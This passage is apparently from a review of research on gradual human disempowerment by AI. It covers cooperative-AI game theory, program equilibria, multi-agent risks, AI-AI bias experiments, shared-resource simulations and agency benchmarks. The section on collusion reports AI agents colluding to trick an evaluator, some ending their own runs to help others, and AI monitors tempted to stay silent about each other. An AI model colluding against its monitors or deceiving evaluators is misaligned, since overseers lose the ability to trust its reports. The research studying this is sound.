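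He also tests the account against the US federal budget. By his classification, annual spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. He says its share of total federal spending fell from about 86% to 52%. The 2024 figures can't both be right, because $92 billion is 52% of only about $177 billion, and the federal government spends trillions. The percentages may be prevention's share of prevention and emergency spending combined. Even if the decline is real, most of it happened before governments used advanced AI, and it is a decline in spending, not in officials' ability to make decisions.

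Sahoo acknowledges that his evidence comes from one country, that the rates are uncertain, and that smooth equations can't represent revolutions or sudden reforms. He also treats S as an outside influence, although politicians and companies may stir up outrage on purpose. The missing recovery term matters more than any of these limits. When the model includes rebuilding, institutions keep 23% of their capacity indefinitely. Whether that is enough to overrule an AI depends on a threshold that Sahoo's equations don't define.

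## Game theory from cooperative-AI laboratories

Oberman modelled one adviser and one user, and Sahoo modelled one institution. Neither model included the competition that Kulveit and colleagues say pushes firms and states to hand decisions to AI. Game theorists study such competition, and researchers at a few university laboratories now examine how it works when the competitors are AI systems.

Suppose two competing firms both require a manager to approve every large decision. Approval prevents expensive mistakes, but it takes time. A firm that drops it while its rival keeps it can move faster and win customers. If both drop it, neither wins customers from the other, and both make more mistakes. The table gives each outcome a value, with firm A's first. The firms are invented, but the numbers come from Caspar Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*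 (2022).

| | Firm B keeps approval | Firm B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps approval | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Firm A drops approval | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever firm B does, firm A gets 1 more by dropping approval, and the same is true for firm B. A loyal AI adviser with accurate information would therefore tell its firm to drop it. If both firms followed this advice, each would get 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both kept approval.

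This is a prisoner's dilemma in which keeping approval means cooperating and dropping it means defecting. AI systems that each serve their owner well can still produce a result that neither owner wants. If this happened across a whole economy, people could lose their role in decisions without any AI disobeying anyone.

### What the laboratories study

The main example is FOCAL, Conitzer's lab at Carnegie Mellon. Oesterheld, a doctoral student there, is its assistant director. Conitzer and Oesterheld's *Foundations of Cooperative AI* proposes a game theory for highly advanced AI agents, focused on achieving cooperation. In a talk with the same title, Conitzer (2023) called the failures that interest the lab "tragedies of algorithmic interaction".

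In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, Conitzer argues that developers can build AI agents that are fundamentally unlike human players, which may offer new ways to avoid such tragedies. But he says many of researchers' intuitions about rational choice start to fail with these agents.

The Cooperative AI Lab at King's College London works on cooperation between AI agents, coordination between AI and people, and how machines can learn human values. It has released SocialJax, a set of simulated social dilemmas for training AI agents. The Jinesis Lab at the University of Toronto and researchers at ETH Zürich also work on cooperation between language models, partly with FOCAL.

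### Programs that read each other's code

In a program game, the two firms don't choose directly. Each submits a program that will choose for it, and each program can read the other's code before deciding. Several researchers proposed this set-up independently, starting in the 1980s, and they found the same simple program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

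If both firms submit this program, both cooperate and get 3. If firm A submits anything else, firm B's program detects the difference and defects, so firm A gets at most 1. Neither firm can gain by changing its program alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium between programs is called a program equilibrium.

Reading the code changes the outcome because it lets a firm make its cooperation depend on the other's. In the ordinary game, a firm that defects can still hope that its rival cooperates, but here changing its program also changes what the rival does.

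However, the programs have to match exactly. If firm B's programmer adds an extra space, the programs differ and both firms get 1. The same happens if one programmer words the same rule differently, as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate". Programs that firms write separately would almost never match.

Looser checks on an opponent's code are easy to cheat. In Daniel Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code. He thinks the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

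### Predicting behaviour instead of matching text

A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. The obvious method is to run the other program and copy its action. But if both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and neither reaches a decision.

In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld solved this with a small amount of chance. His program, the ε-grounded Fair Bot, works as follows:

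1. With a small probability ε (epsilon), cooperate immediately.
2. Otherwise, run the other program with this program as its opponent, and copy the result.

When two such programs meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. Each simulated program has a chance of ε of cooperating immediately, which ends the chain. Each program above it copies that cooperation, so both real programs always cooperate. If ε is 0.1, the chain has 10 programs on average, and about one chain in 200 has more than 50.

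A rival program can't gain by defecting. With ε at 0.1, a program that always defects gets 4 when its opponent cooperates (10% of the time) and 1 when its opponent defects (90% of the time), for an average of 1.3.

| Program submitted against Oesterheld's, with ε = 0.1 | Its average payoff |
|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 |
| Cooperates half the time, at random | 2.15 |
| Always defects | 1.3 |

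In general, constant defection earns 1 + 3ε. This is no better than 3 as long as ε is at most two-thirds, the limit Oesterheld gives.

Spacing and wording no longer matter, because the program only looks at what its opponent does. It also cooperates with programs built on a different idea, such as one that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate and defects if it finds none. Two of these proof-searching programs cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". A proof of it would make both programs cooperate, so the condition holds, the proof exists, and both programs find it.

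Oesterheld showed that his program and several proof-based ones cooperate with one another in any pairing. The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself defects against all of them.

Simulation has a practical advantage over proof, because it is very hard to prove what a large neural network will do, but anyone who has the network can run it. However, simulations can multiply when there are more than two players. A program with two opponents has to simulate both, and each of those simulates two more. If the chance of a program acting without simulating, ε, is 0.1, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the number grows without limit.

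Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, fixed this problem by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program uses the list to work out which round of an imaginary repeated game it is in. It passes a shortened list to the programs it simulates, which puts them in earlier rounds, and the simulations stop at round one. Without a shared list, players find it harder to deter defection. If one of three players defects only occasionally, one opponent may see the defection in its simulation while the other doesn't, so they fail to punish it together.

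All these results assume that a firm can see the exact decision procedure its rival will use. Few companies would publish that much, and Oesterheld himself expects players usually won't see each other's full code. He considers institutions the clearest existing parallel, since outsiders can read their laws and constitutions.

### Cooperation between similar agents

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and colleagues claim that players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, even if they see only how similar they are to each other. This is relevant to AI because many agents run on the same few models, so two opponents may decide in nearly the same way.

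Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, give a simple version of the mathematics. Let b, the similarity between two players, be the chance that if one changes its action, the other makes the same change. In the example of the two firms, both start by cooperating and get 3. A firm that defects gets 1 if its rival also defects and 4 if it doesn't, for an expected payoff of 4 − 3b. When b is 20%, defecting is worth 3.4, so cooperation breaks down. When b is 50%, defecting is worth 2.5, so cooperation is stable. Defecting and cooperating are worth the same when b is one-third.

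When b is above one-third, mutual defection is also unstable, because a firm that switches to cooperating expects a payoff of 3b, which is more than the 1 it gets by defecting. In program games, by contrast, two programs that always defect also form an equilibrium, so the players still have to settle on the cooperative one.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Under causal decision theory, a firm should ignore the connection between its choice and the other firm's, and defect, because neither choice causes the other. Evidential decision theory instead has the firm treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do.

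Language models also differ in how they respond to similar opponents. Kundu and colleagues, including Conitzer, told nine models how similar they were to their opponents. Six went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, then fell to zero at higher levels. With only 10 trials per setting, small differences mean little.

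More troublingly, the source of the score made little difference to the models' behavior. Scores based on answers to moral dilemmas had nearly the same effect as scores based on science questions, and Gemini and Claude even responded to scores made of random noise. When models judged similarity themselves by reading an opponent's reasoning, they regularly concluded that the opponent was very like them. A hostile agent could exploit this by claiming to be similar and then defecting.

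### Whose preferences an AI should follow

When an AI model serves millions of people, its developers have to deal with those people's disagreements. Developers commonly train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to decide which people give feedback, what kind they give, and how to combine it.

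A standard puzzle from that field shows why the method of combining judgements matters. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three possible answers to a sensitive question. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Whichever answer the model gives, a majority would prefer one specific alternative. A developer that simply trains on all the judgements together still gets a model that gives some answer, but no one has decided why it should be that one.

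A survey of the work that followed, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), reports that researchers have found conditions under which existing training methods provably violate basic standards for combining preferences. It treats alignment partly as a search for fair principles for including people's different values. This is the part of FOCAL's work closest to politics because it makes the choice of whom to count explicit, though counting everyone still depends on the developer's willingness to do so.

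### How groups of AI systems fail

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, offer the broadest map of what can go wrong between AI systems. Its 44 authors include Conitzer and Oesterheld as well as Kulveit, Gavenčiak and Kasirzadeh, though the report specifies that an author need not endorse every claim in it. It divides failures into three types:

- **Miscoordination**, when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Two self-driving cars might both want to avoid a crash but follow different conventions about who goes first.
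- **Conflict**, when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as in the prisoner's dilemma or an arms race.
- **Collusion**, when agents cooperate although people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

Seven risk factors make these failures more likely.

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents hide what they know, so they deceive one another or fail to reach a bargain |
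| Network effects | A small change to a few agents or their connections changes how the whole group behaves |
| Selection pressures | Training and users' choices favour agents with undesirable traits |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep adapting to one another, which creates feedback loops |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or they can make believable threats |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has |
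| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents can attack, or suffer attacks, in new ways |

Parts of the report by Hammond and colleagues are close to work on gradual disempowerment. They expect autonomous agents to have a competitive advantage over systems with people "in the loop", and Kulveit's team gives the same reason for the loss of human decision-making. The report's discussion of emergent agency overlaps with the Prague group's work on hierarchical agency. Hammond and colleagues also argue that aligning each AI with its user won't prevent conflict if the users' interests differ.

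A taxonomy can help researchers notice a danger but not estimate how likely it is. Hammond and colleagues support their categories with real events, earlier research and a few new experiments, and they call for new methods of finding out how probable and severe the risks are.

### Which arrangements help current models cooperate

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ways to make cooperation advantageous. The authors, who include Conitzer, come from FOCAL, the Jinesis Lab and European institutes. They had six language models play one another in social dilemmas, and every recent model consistently defected in one-off games with no special arrangement. The team then added four arrangements from game theory.

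With repetition, the same players meet again and can reward or punish earlier behaviour. With reputation, players change partners but can see how each new partner has behaved. With mediation, players can hand their decision to a third party whose rules they know in advance. With contracts, players agree to pay one another depending on what they do.

The two firms could sign a contract under which a firm that drops approval pays the other 2. A firm that dropped approval alone would then get 2 instead of 4, less than the 3 it would get for keeping it. If its rival dropped approval, a firm that kept it would get 2 instead of 0, more than the 1 it would get for dropping it too. Each firm would therefore do better by keeping approval, whatever the other did.

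Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports the results on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). It also describes a simulation in which models that earned more became more common, as they might in a market.

| Arrangement | Average score | After selection for high earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation (partner's own record) | 0.321 | – |
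| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without repetition, mediation or contracts, competition eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. The hammer manufacturer's problem is similar but larger, because a considerate employer has to automate or close. When one of these arrangements was in place, the same competitive pressure favoured cooperation. This gives hope that rival firms could agree to keep people involved, provided they want an agreement and someone enforces it.

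The ranking is provisional. Tewolde notes that the team tested only one or two versions of each arrangement, so a better reputation system might do well. The games are also far simpler than a market.

### When cooperation harms people outside the game

In all these games, cooperation is good because the payoffs cover only the players. But if two AI agents set prices for rival shops, their cooperation would also affect a third party, the customers.

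| | Each shop gains | Customers gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shops compete | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Both keep prices high | 3 | 0 | 6 |

The shops face the same dilemma as before, and Oesterheld's program would let them escape it at their customers' expense. If AI systems ran much of the economy, nearly everyone might be outside such an agreement.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) treats cooperation between AIs as the danger from the start. Some safety methods rely on one AI to check another. If both AIs prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting, but each is tempted to report the other, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the developer wants them to defect by reporting. The paper cites reports on the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incidents, which describe AI agents working together to trick an evaluator, with some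 ending their own runs to get information for others.

Duclaux and colleagues extended program games to cases where each program has only partial information about its opponent. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that simulated selection produced. They conclude that controlling what agents know about one another matters for safety. This makes transparency a difficult policy, because it helps rivals keep useful agreements but also helps AI systems conspire.

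People would also struggle to join such agreements directly. Nobody can read or run a person's code, and a person is unlikely to score highly on similarity to a language model. Institutions with clear rules or AI delegates acting for individuals could take part, but people would then depend on those institutions or delegates.

### Bargaining power

A second problem concerns the players who do take part. Tennenholtz, who named program equilibrium, proved in 2004 that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least its minimax payoff. This is the most a player can secure when everyone else tries to keep its payoff as low as possible, and it is 1 in the example of the two firms.

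Programs can therefore also sustain unfair results. Suppose firm A cooperates 60% of the time while firm B always cooperates. Firm A then averages 3.4 and firm B averages 1.8. Firm B accepts this because firm A's program would otherwise always defect, leaving firm B with 1. Many game theorists welcome such theorems, but Oesterheld told Filan that he has "very mixed feelings" about them because they permit many very bad outcomes.

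The theory treats each player's minimum payoff as fixed, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI will change it. A hypothetical example of a company and its workers shows how much this matters.

| | Company alone can produce | Workers alone can produce | Together | What the workers can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0 | 2 | 10 | 2 to 10 |
| After automation | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 to 1 |

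In both cases, the two sides produce the most by working together, and a deal can leave both better off than no deal. But after automation, the workers can get at most 1 of the 10 from a deal. If machines could produce all 10, the company would have no reason to make a deal, and the workers would effectively no longer be players. Better arrangements for cooperation wouldn't help, because Tewolde and colleagues guarantee only that players can do better than they would without such an arrangement.

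### The researchers' answers

Tewolde writes that more cooperation isn't automatically safer, so researchers should also test who gains from it and who loses. He and his colleagues are now studying whether stronger agents exploit weaker ones and whether arrangements that help agents cooperate also help them collude against others. He also proposes "mechanism cards", which would list what each arrangement requires, how well it worked in tests, and what safety failures researchers saw.

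Oesterheld responds to the unfair outcomes by looking for settings with fewer equilibria. Players who know less about each other have fewer ways to threaten each other, and he points out that in some results on similarity, only good equilibria remain. This would help two similar AI agents, but it would be less help to a worker facing a company, because the worker is neither similar to the company nor as strong.

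Hammond and colleagues list "agentic inequality" among the ethical problems that groups of AI agents raise, and Conitzer, in work on social choice, asks whose preferences should count. Both treat the loss of influence as a question of fairness, but neither explains how people could keep enough bargaining power to insist on a fair outcome.

Game theory could still help if its models let today's choices affect future bargaining power. Before automation, the workers in the example could demand a permanent share of what the machines will produce. The company might promise one, but after automation it would do better by keeping everything. A publicly readable computer program that paid the workers automatically would make the promise believable if the company couldn't replace the program later, which program games assume. In reality, a court or a government would have to prevent the company from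 replacing it, and Kulveit's team expects governments to need those workers less as well.

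## Experiments on how language models treat people and shared resources

Researchers can find out what a language model prefers by giving it the same choice many times and changing one detail, whereas game theorists have to assume what each player prefers. Researchers have used such tests to see whether AI systems favour offers written by AI, whether groups of AI agents can share a resource without exhausting it, and whether chatbots leave decisions to their users.

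### Choosing between human and machine descriptions

Economists often study hiring discrimination by sending out job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In a 2007 Swedish study, employers received identical letters under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) adapted this design to test whether language models discriminate against people in general. Three of the six authors, including Kulveit and Gavenčiak, belong to ACS in Prague. The final version, *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

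The main experiment worked as follows:

1. The researchers took 109 products from an online shop, along with their human-written descriptions.
2. GPT-4 reduced each description to a list of features and left out the sales prose.
3. A language model wrote a new description from that list.
4. A model read both descriptions, without being told who wrote them, and had to recommend one product even if the two seemed identical.
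5. The researchers repeated the choice with the descriptions in the opposite order.

They ran a similar test on 100 scientific papers. A model wrote a new abstract from each paper's full text, and another model chose which paper to include in a literature review. The researchers had to limit the length of the new abstracts, which otherwise came out two to three times as long as the originals. The journal version added 250 film summaries, which the models wrote from only the title and year. This comparison is looser because the two summaries of a film could differ in content as well as style.

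In the preprint, GPT-4 chose its own product descriptions 87% or 88% of the time, depending on the instructions used to write them, while human judges chose them about 28% of the time. GPT-4 chose its own abstracts 77% of the time, and human judges chose them 60% of the time. The journal version gives averages for five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5.

| Text | Models chose the AI version | People chose the AI version | Gap in percentage points |
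|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, products | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| GPT-4, papers | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| GPT-4, films | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| GPT-3.5, products | 66% | 29% | 37 |
| GPT-3.5, papers | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| GPT-3.5, films | 56% | 57% | −1 |

The result is striking for products and much weaker elsewhere. For GPT-3.5's film summaries, there is no sign of a bias at all.

### Order effects and the human judges

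Language models also tend to pick whichever option comes first. Suppose a model does this in 80% of cases and, in the other 20%, picks the AI-written text nine times out of ten. Since each pair appears in both orders, the choices in the 80% split evenly between human and AI text. The model therefore picks the AI-written text 58% of the time overall, which understates its preference in the cases where order doesn't decide the choice.

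*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), by Dmitrij Żatuchin of the Estonian Entrepreneurship University of Applied Sciences, re-analysed the published data and found that the order of the texts alone decided about 40% of items in a typical run, among the runs that recorded it. Some models favoured the second text rather than the first. Llama 3.1 chose its own product descriptions over human ones 63% of the time, but 83% once Żatuchin removed the items that order had decided. Before this correction, Llama appeared to favour its own descriptions about 20 percentage points less than the other models did. Afterwards, that difference almost disappeared.

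Order effects can therefore distort comparisons between models. But they pull results towards 50%, so they can't explain why the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions nine times out of ten.

The figures for human judges are less reliable, and Laurito and colleagues call this part of the study preliminary. They needed a human comparison because AI-written text might be better, in which case choosing it would be good judgement. They recruited 13 research assistants through an online job board, and six judged each set of texts without knowing who had written what. With so few judges, one or two people with unusual tastes could shift the average considerably. The judges also weren't shoppers spending their own money.

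The gap between human and model preferences also depends on how the researchers counted answers. The preprint includes judges' "no preference" answers in the human totals but leaves out the models' invalid answers. Of 279 human judgements on GPT-4's abstracts, 167 favoured the AI version, 88 favoured the original and 24 favoured neither. Excluding the undecided answers raises the share of human judgements favouring the AI version from 60% to 65%, which narrows the gap with GPT-4's own choices from 17 points to 12.

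In the preprint, Laurito and colleagues concluded that the models discriminated when choosing products, but called the result for papers inconclusive. People mostly disliked the AI-written product descriptions, so the models were probably not responding to quality that shoppers would notice, though the researchers allow that the models might be "superhuman" shoppers. People mostly liked GPT-4's abstracts, so GPT-4 may just write better ones. An abstract is also a sample of the paper's writing, so readers have a legitimate reason to judge the paper by its style, whereas a product's description doesn't show how well the product was built.

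The journal version drops this distinction and treats any preference stronger than the human one as evidence of bias, including preferences for papers and films. The preprint's caution about papers seems better justified, because a model that recommends the clearer abstract isn't necessarily discriminating against anyone. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts with AI rewrites and preferred the rewrites for clarity, but still preferred many of the originals overall.

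Zekai Yu (2025) raised similar doubts in a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*. Yu suggested that the models might be reacting to a style they had learned to favor rather than to who wrote the text, and that amateur human writing might be less polished. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that shops often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that academics work hard on their abstracts. They accepted that style might be the cause, but argued that treating prose style as evidence about a product would still be a mistake and that people would lose out either way. They also agreed that the study needed more human judges with more varied backgrounds.

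### Where the preference comes from

Żatuchin found no sign that models favour only their own writing. If they did, a seller who wrote with one company's AI might lose customers who shopped with another's. For products, models chose their own text over human text 78.8% of the time and other models' text over human text 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of text, the advantage for a model's own writing was about 2 points, which could easily be chance. The study would probably have detected an advantage of 4 points or more. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and notes that the question affects his business, but anyone can recompute his figures from the public data.

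A preference for AI writing that all models share puts a seller who writes without AI at a disadvantage whichever model the buyer uses. If each model favored only its own writing, that seller would compete on fairly equal terms whenever the buyer and the rival seller used models from different companies.

All five models in these data are now obsolete, and the later experiments changed the task as well as the models. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), language models preferred AI-written summaries to human ones, even when a smaller model had written them. The preference was stronger when the two summaries shared less wording, and the order of the options had more influence when the summaries were very similar. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model also rated AI-written stories more favourably than human ones, in disagreement with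 human judges who had read the same unlabelled texts. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers favoured AI-written research papers, which had shorter sentences, more varied vocabulary and longer words. These features might explain the preference, but the evidence for this is only a correlation.

Hiring is a more consequential case, since applicants and employers may both use language models. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) examined whether models that screen applicants favour writing like their own. Żatuchin lists this study among those that found models favouring their own text, some more than others. The shared preference in the product data may therefore not hold for every task.

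Naming the author can have the opposite effect. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that AI judges gave lower scores to texts with a language model's name on them than to texts with a human name. This supports Yu's interpretation, because a model loyal to AI authors should have favoured the AI names. Models seem to favour the style of AI writing rather than AI authors.

Retrieval systems offer the best evidence on how such a preference could arise. A dense retriever turns a question and each document into lists of numbers, then ranks documents by how close their numbers are to the question's. Earlier researchers had found that these systems rank AI-written passages above human passages with the same meaning. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), William Xion and Wolfgang Nejdl of the L3S Research Center in Hannover noticed that all the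 systems in those tests had trained on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search queries and matching passages. They therefore tested retrievers before and after that training, using passages by people and rewrites by the language model Llama 2.

The table gives their scores, out of 100, for how well each system put a relevant passage of each kind in first place.

| Retriever and set of questions | Before: human / AI passages | After: human / AI passages |
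|---|---|---|
| Contriever, scientific claims | 27.7 / 22.7 | 24.0 / 31.0 |
| Contriever, general questions | 23.5 / 19.6 | 25.9 / 32.5 |
| E5, scientific claims | 5.3 / 20.3 | 9.3 / 13.7 |
| E5, general questions | 33.2 / 19.7 | 11.2 / 13.3 |

Before training on MS MARCO, the two retrievers did not consistently rank either AI or human passages higher. After training, both ranked AI passages higher on both sets of questions. Microsoft released MS MARCO in 2016, before modern chatbots existed, so a retriever can come to favour AI text without being trained on any. Training on AI-written passages also produced a strong preference for AI text.

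A popular explanation for the preference is that AI text is more predictable and that systems reward predictability. Xion and Nejdl tested this for their retrievers and found that predictability matched relevance hardly better than chance. The explanation may still hold for chatbots, because a retriever is much simpler than a chatbot weighing two offers, and Żatuchin cites research in which AI judges gave higher scores to predictable text regardless of who wrote it. If training creates the preference, developers may be able to train it away, provided someone tests for it and buyers care.

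### AI agents that share a lake

People have long managed shared fisheries and pastures by agreeing on limits. Piatti, Jin and colleagues, who work at universities including ETH Zürich, Toronto and Michigan, tested whether language models can do the same. Their paper, *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), describes a simulation called GovSim, in which five agents running on the same model fish from one lake.

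The lake starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch, see what everyone caught, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months.

If each agent takes 10 tons a month, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each tries to take 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the agents empty the lake in the third. Each agent then ends up with 32 tons, whereas taking 10 a month would have given it 120 over the year. But as in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent still gains by taking a little extra while the others hold back.

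Piatti's team also used versions with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, for a total of 15 runs per model. GPT-4o did best and kept the resource going for the full year in eight runs. Claude 3 Opus managed seven, GPT-4-turbo six, Qwen-110B three and GPT-4 one. Many of the other models exhausted the resource in the first month.

The failures seem to come more from poor foresight than from selfishness. When the researchers asked the models to choose a catch without group discussion, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also sustained the resource for longer. More capable models may well beat GPT-4o's 53%, so that figure mainly describes the models of 2024.

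Other researchers have since changed the setup so that the agents write and vote on rules for the fishery, which the simulation then enforces (*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, 2026). The table combines the results of this study with those of Piatti and colleagues.

| Change to the simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents learn the catch above which stocks will fall if everyone exceeds it | The resource lasts 4 months longer on average |
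| Agents can't talk to one another | They overuse the resource by 22% |
| A selfish newcomer joins after three months | GPT-4o's full-year survival rate falls from 53% to 33% |
| Agents make their own rules, with plenty of fish | The whole group survives more often, by 22.5 percentage points |
| Agents make their own rules, with too few fish for everyone | No advantage |

Piatti's team present the information about the safe catch as a kind of moral reasoning about what would happen if everybody acted as the agent does. But the message also gives the agents a figure they would otherwise have to calculate. It could help a model that acts considerately but is bad at arithmetic, or one that acts purely selfishly but now has information about how much it could lose.

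The models' self-made rules helped only when there was enough for everyone. This limits their value to people who fear losing influence, because AI could leave those people competing with richer or more productive parties for land and energy.

GovSim's agents also have equal rights to the lake, whereas gradual disempowerment is about parties whose positions become very unequal. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a closer simulation, in which one agent has the formal right to seize everything left in the shared pool. Cooperation therefore depends partly on how that agent treats the others, who can't stop it.

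No people fish in these simulated lakes, so good scores don't rule out cooperation at outsiders' expense, as with the two shops that kept prices high. Piatti's team suggest adding human players next. That would let researchers test whether agents that cooperate well with copies of themselves also leave a fair share for a slower human.

### Testing whether chatbots support human agency

A chatbot can also weaken someone's control by deciding too much for them, as in Oberman's model of an adviser that builds reliance. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far chatbots do this. The paper is only partly university work. Most of its authors work at small research organisations such as Apart Research and AI Safety Cape Town, while the fourth author, Jacy Reese Anthis, lists the University of Chicago and Stanford alongside the nonprofit Sentience Institute.

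They define human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future willfully by acting in their environment. From this they derived six behaviours to test:

- asking about missing information before answering
- respecting the user's values
- correcting false beliefs
- leaving major life decisions to the user
- helping people learn
- declining to act as a partner or close friend

One language model wrote the 3,000 test messages, and another scored the answers. Each answer started with 10 points and lost some for each fault. In one test, a statistics student asked for help working out why a measure kept falling, but didn't want a direct explanation. A model that replied with guiding questions kept all 10 points, while one that explained the reason scored zero.

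Sturgeon and colleagues tested 25 models and found low to moderate support for users' agency. More capable models weren't consistently better. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting users' values. In the test of respecting values, a user cares about something odd, such as palindromes, and has to give up money or another ordinary benefit for it. A model scores badly if it steers the user towards the benefit.

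This result shows how much the scores depend on what the researchers count as agency. A friend who asked whether a palindrome was really worth a pay cut might be helping someone think. Likewise, when someone explicitly asks a chatbot to make a decision, a refusal goes against their wishes. Sturgeon's team acknowledge such conflicts and discourage people from treating the benchmark as an objective measure of agency. It is more useful for comparing particular behaviours, such as whether a new version of a model makes people's decisions for them more readily than the previous one. Each test is a single simulated message, so the benchmark can't show whether real users come to rely on a chatbot over months.

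### From a biased choice to lost influence

A controlled test can show that one feature of a situation affects what a model does. The product experiment does this well because its two descriptions contained much the same facts and appeared in both orders. The effect on a whole economy depends on everything the experiment held fixed.

To illustrate the possible effect of this bias, suppose every purchase is a choice between two equivalent products, one described by a human and the other by GPT-4. The journal's figures suggest that people would choose the product with the human-written description 64% of the time, while AI systems would choose it 11% of the time.

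| Share of purchases that AI systems decide | Share that goes to sellers with human-written descriptions |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| 10% | 59% |
| Half | 38% |
| All | 11% |

Sellers would probably not accept this for long. They could have an AI write their descriptions, and the disadvantage would disappear once everyone did. The same people would still own the shops and would have lost only what they paid for the AI. Laurito and colleagues call this cost a "gate tax" and expect it to fall hardest on people who can't afford the best models or don't know how to use them.

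They also describe a more speculative future in which only AI-run businesses can use the best models. These businesses might come to trade mainly with one another, so people would lose customers and then the money to compete for new ones. This would support the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. But the 89% in the experiment is equally compatible with people paying a small fee for writing software and with people being excluded from markets. The outcome depends on the price of AI, who may use it and who owns the businesses, none of which was part of the experiment.

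Competition might also remove the bias. The economist Gary Becker argued that under perfect competition, employers that discriminate lose out to those that hire the best workers. Similarly, a company whose AI buys worse products because of how their descriptions are written should lose money to a company with a better buyer. Laurito's team point to later economic models in which discrimination survives because markets are imperfect. Żatuchin's finding suggests one such imperfection. If most companies use models with the same bias, few will have an unbiased buyer, so those that buy badly will lose little to competitors.

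## Evidence from real conversations with AI assistants

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for exchanges that could lead users to believe something false, adopt values that weren't their own, or do something on Claude's advice that they would regret.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain listed Anthropic as their affiliation, Duvenaud listed the University of Toronto, and Raymond Douglas listed both Toronto and ACS. Sharma ran all the experiments and wrote most of the paper, while Douglas and Duvenaud supervised. The team released the paper in January 2026, and it later appeared on the programme of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

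### Situational disempowerment

Sharma's team call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might tell her that the land is poor scrub when endangered species live there. It might pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about the forest. Or she might know what she thinks but, being short of time, ask the chatbot to write her public comment and submit one that misstates her position.

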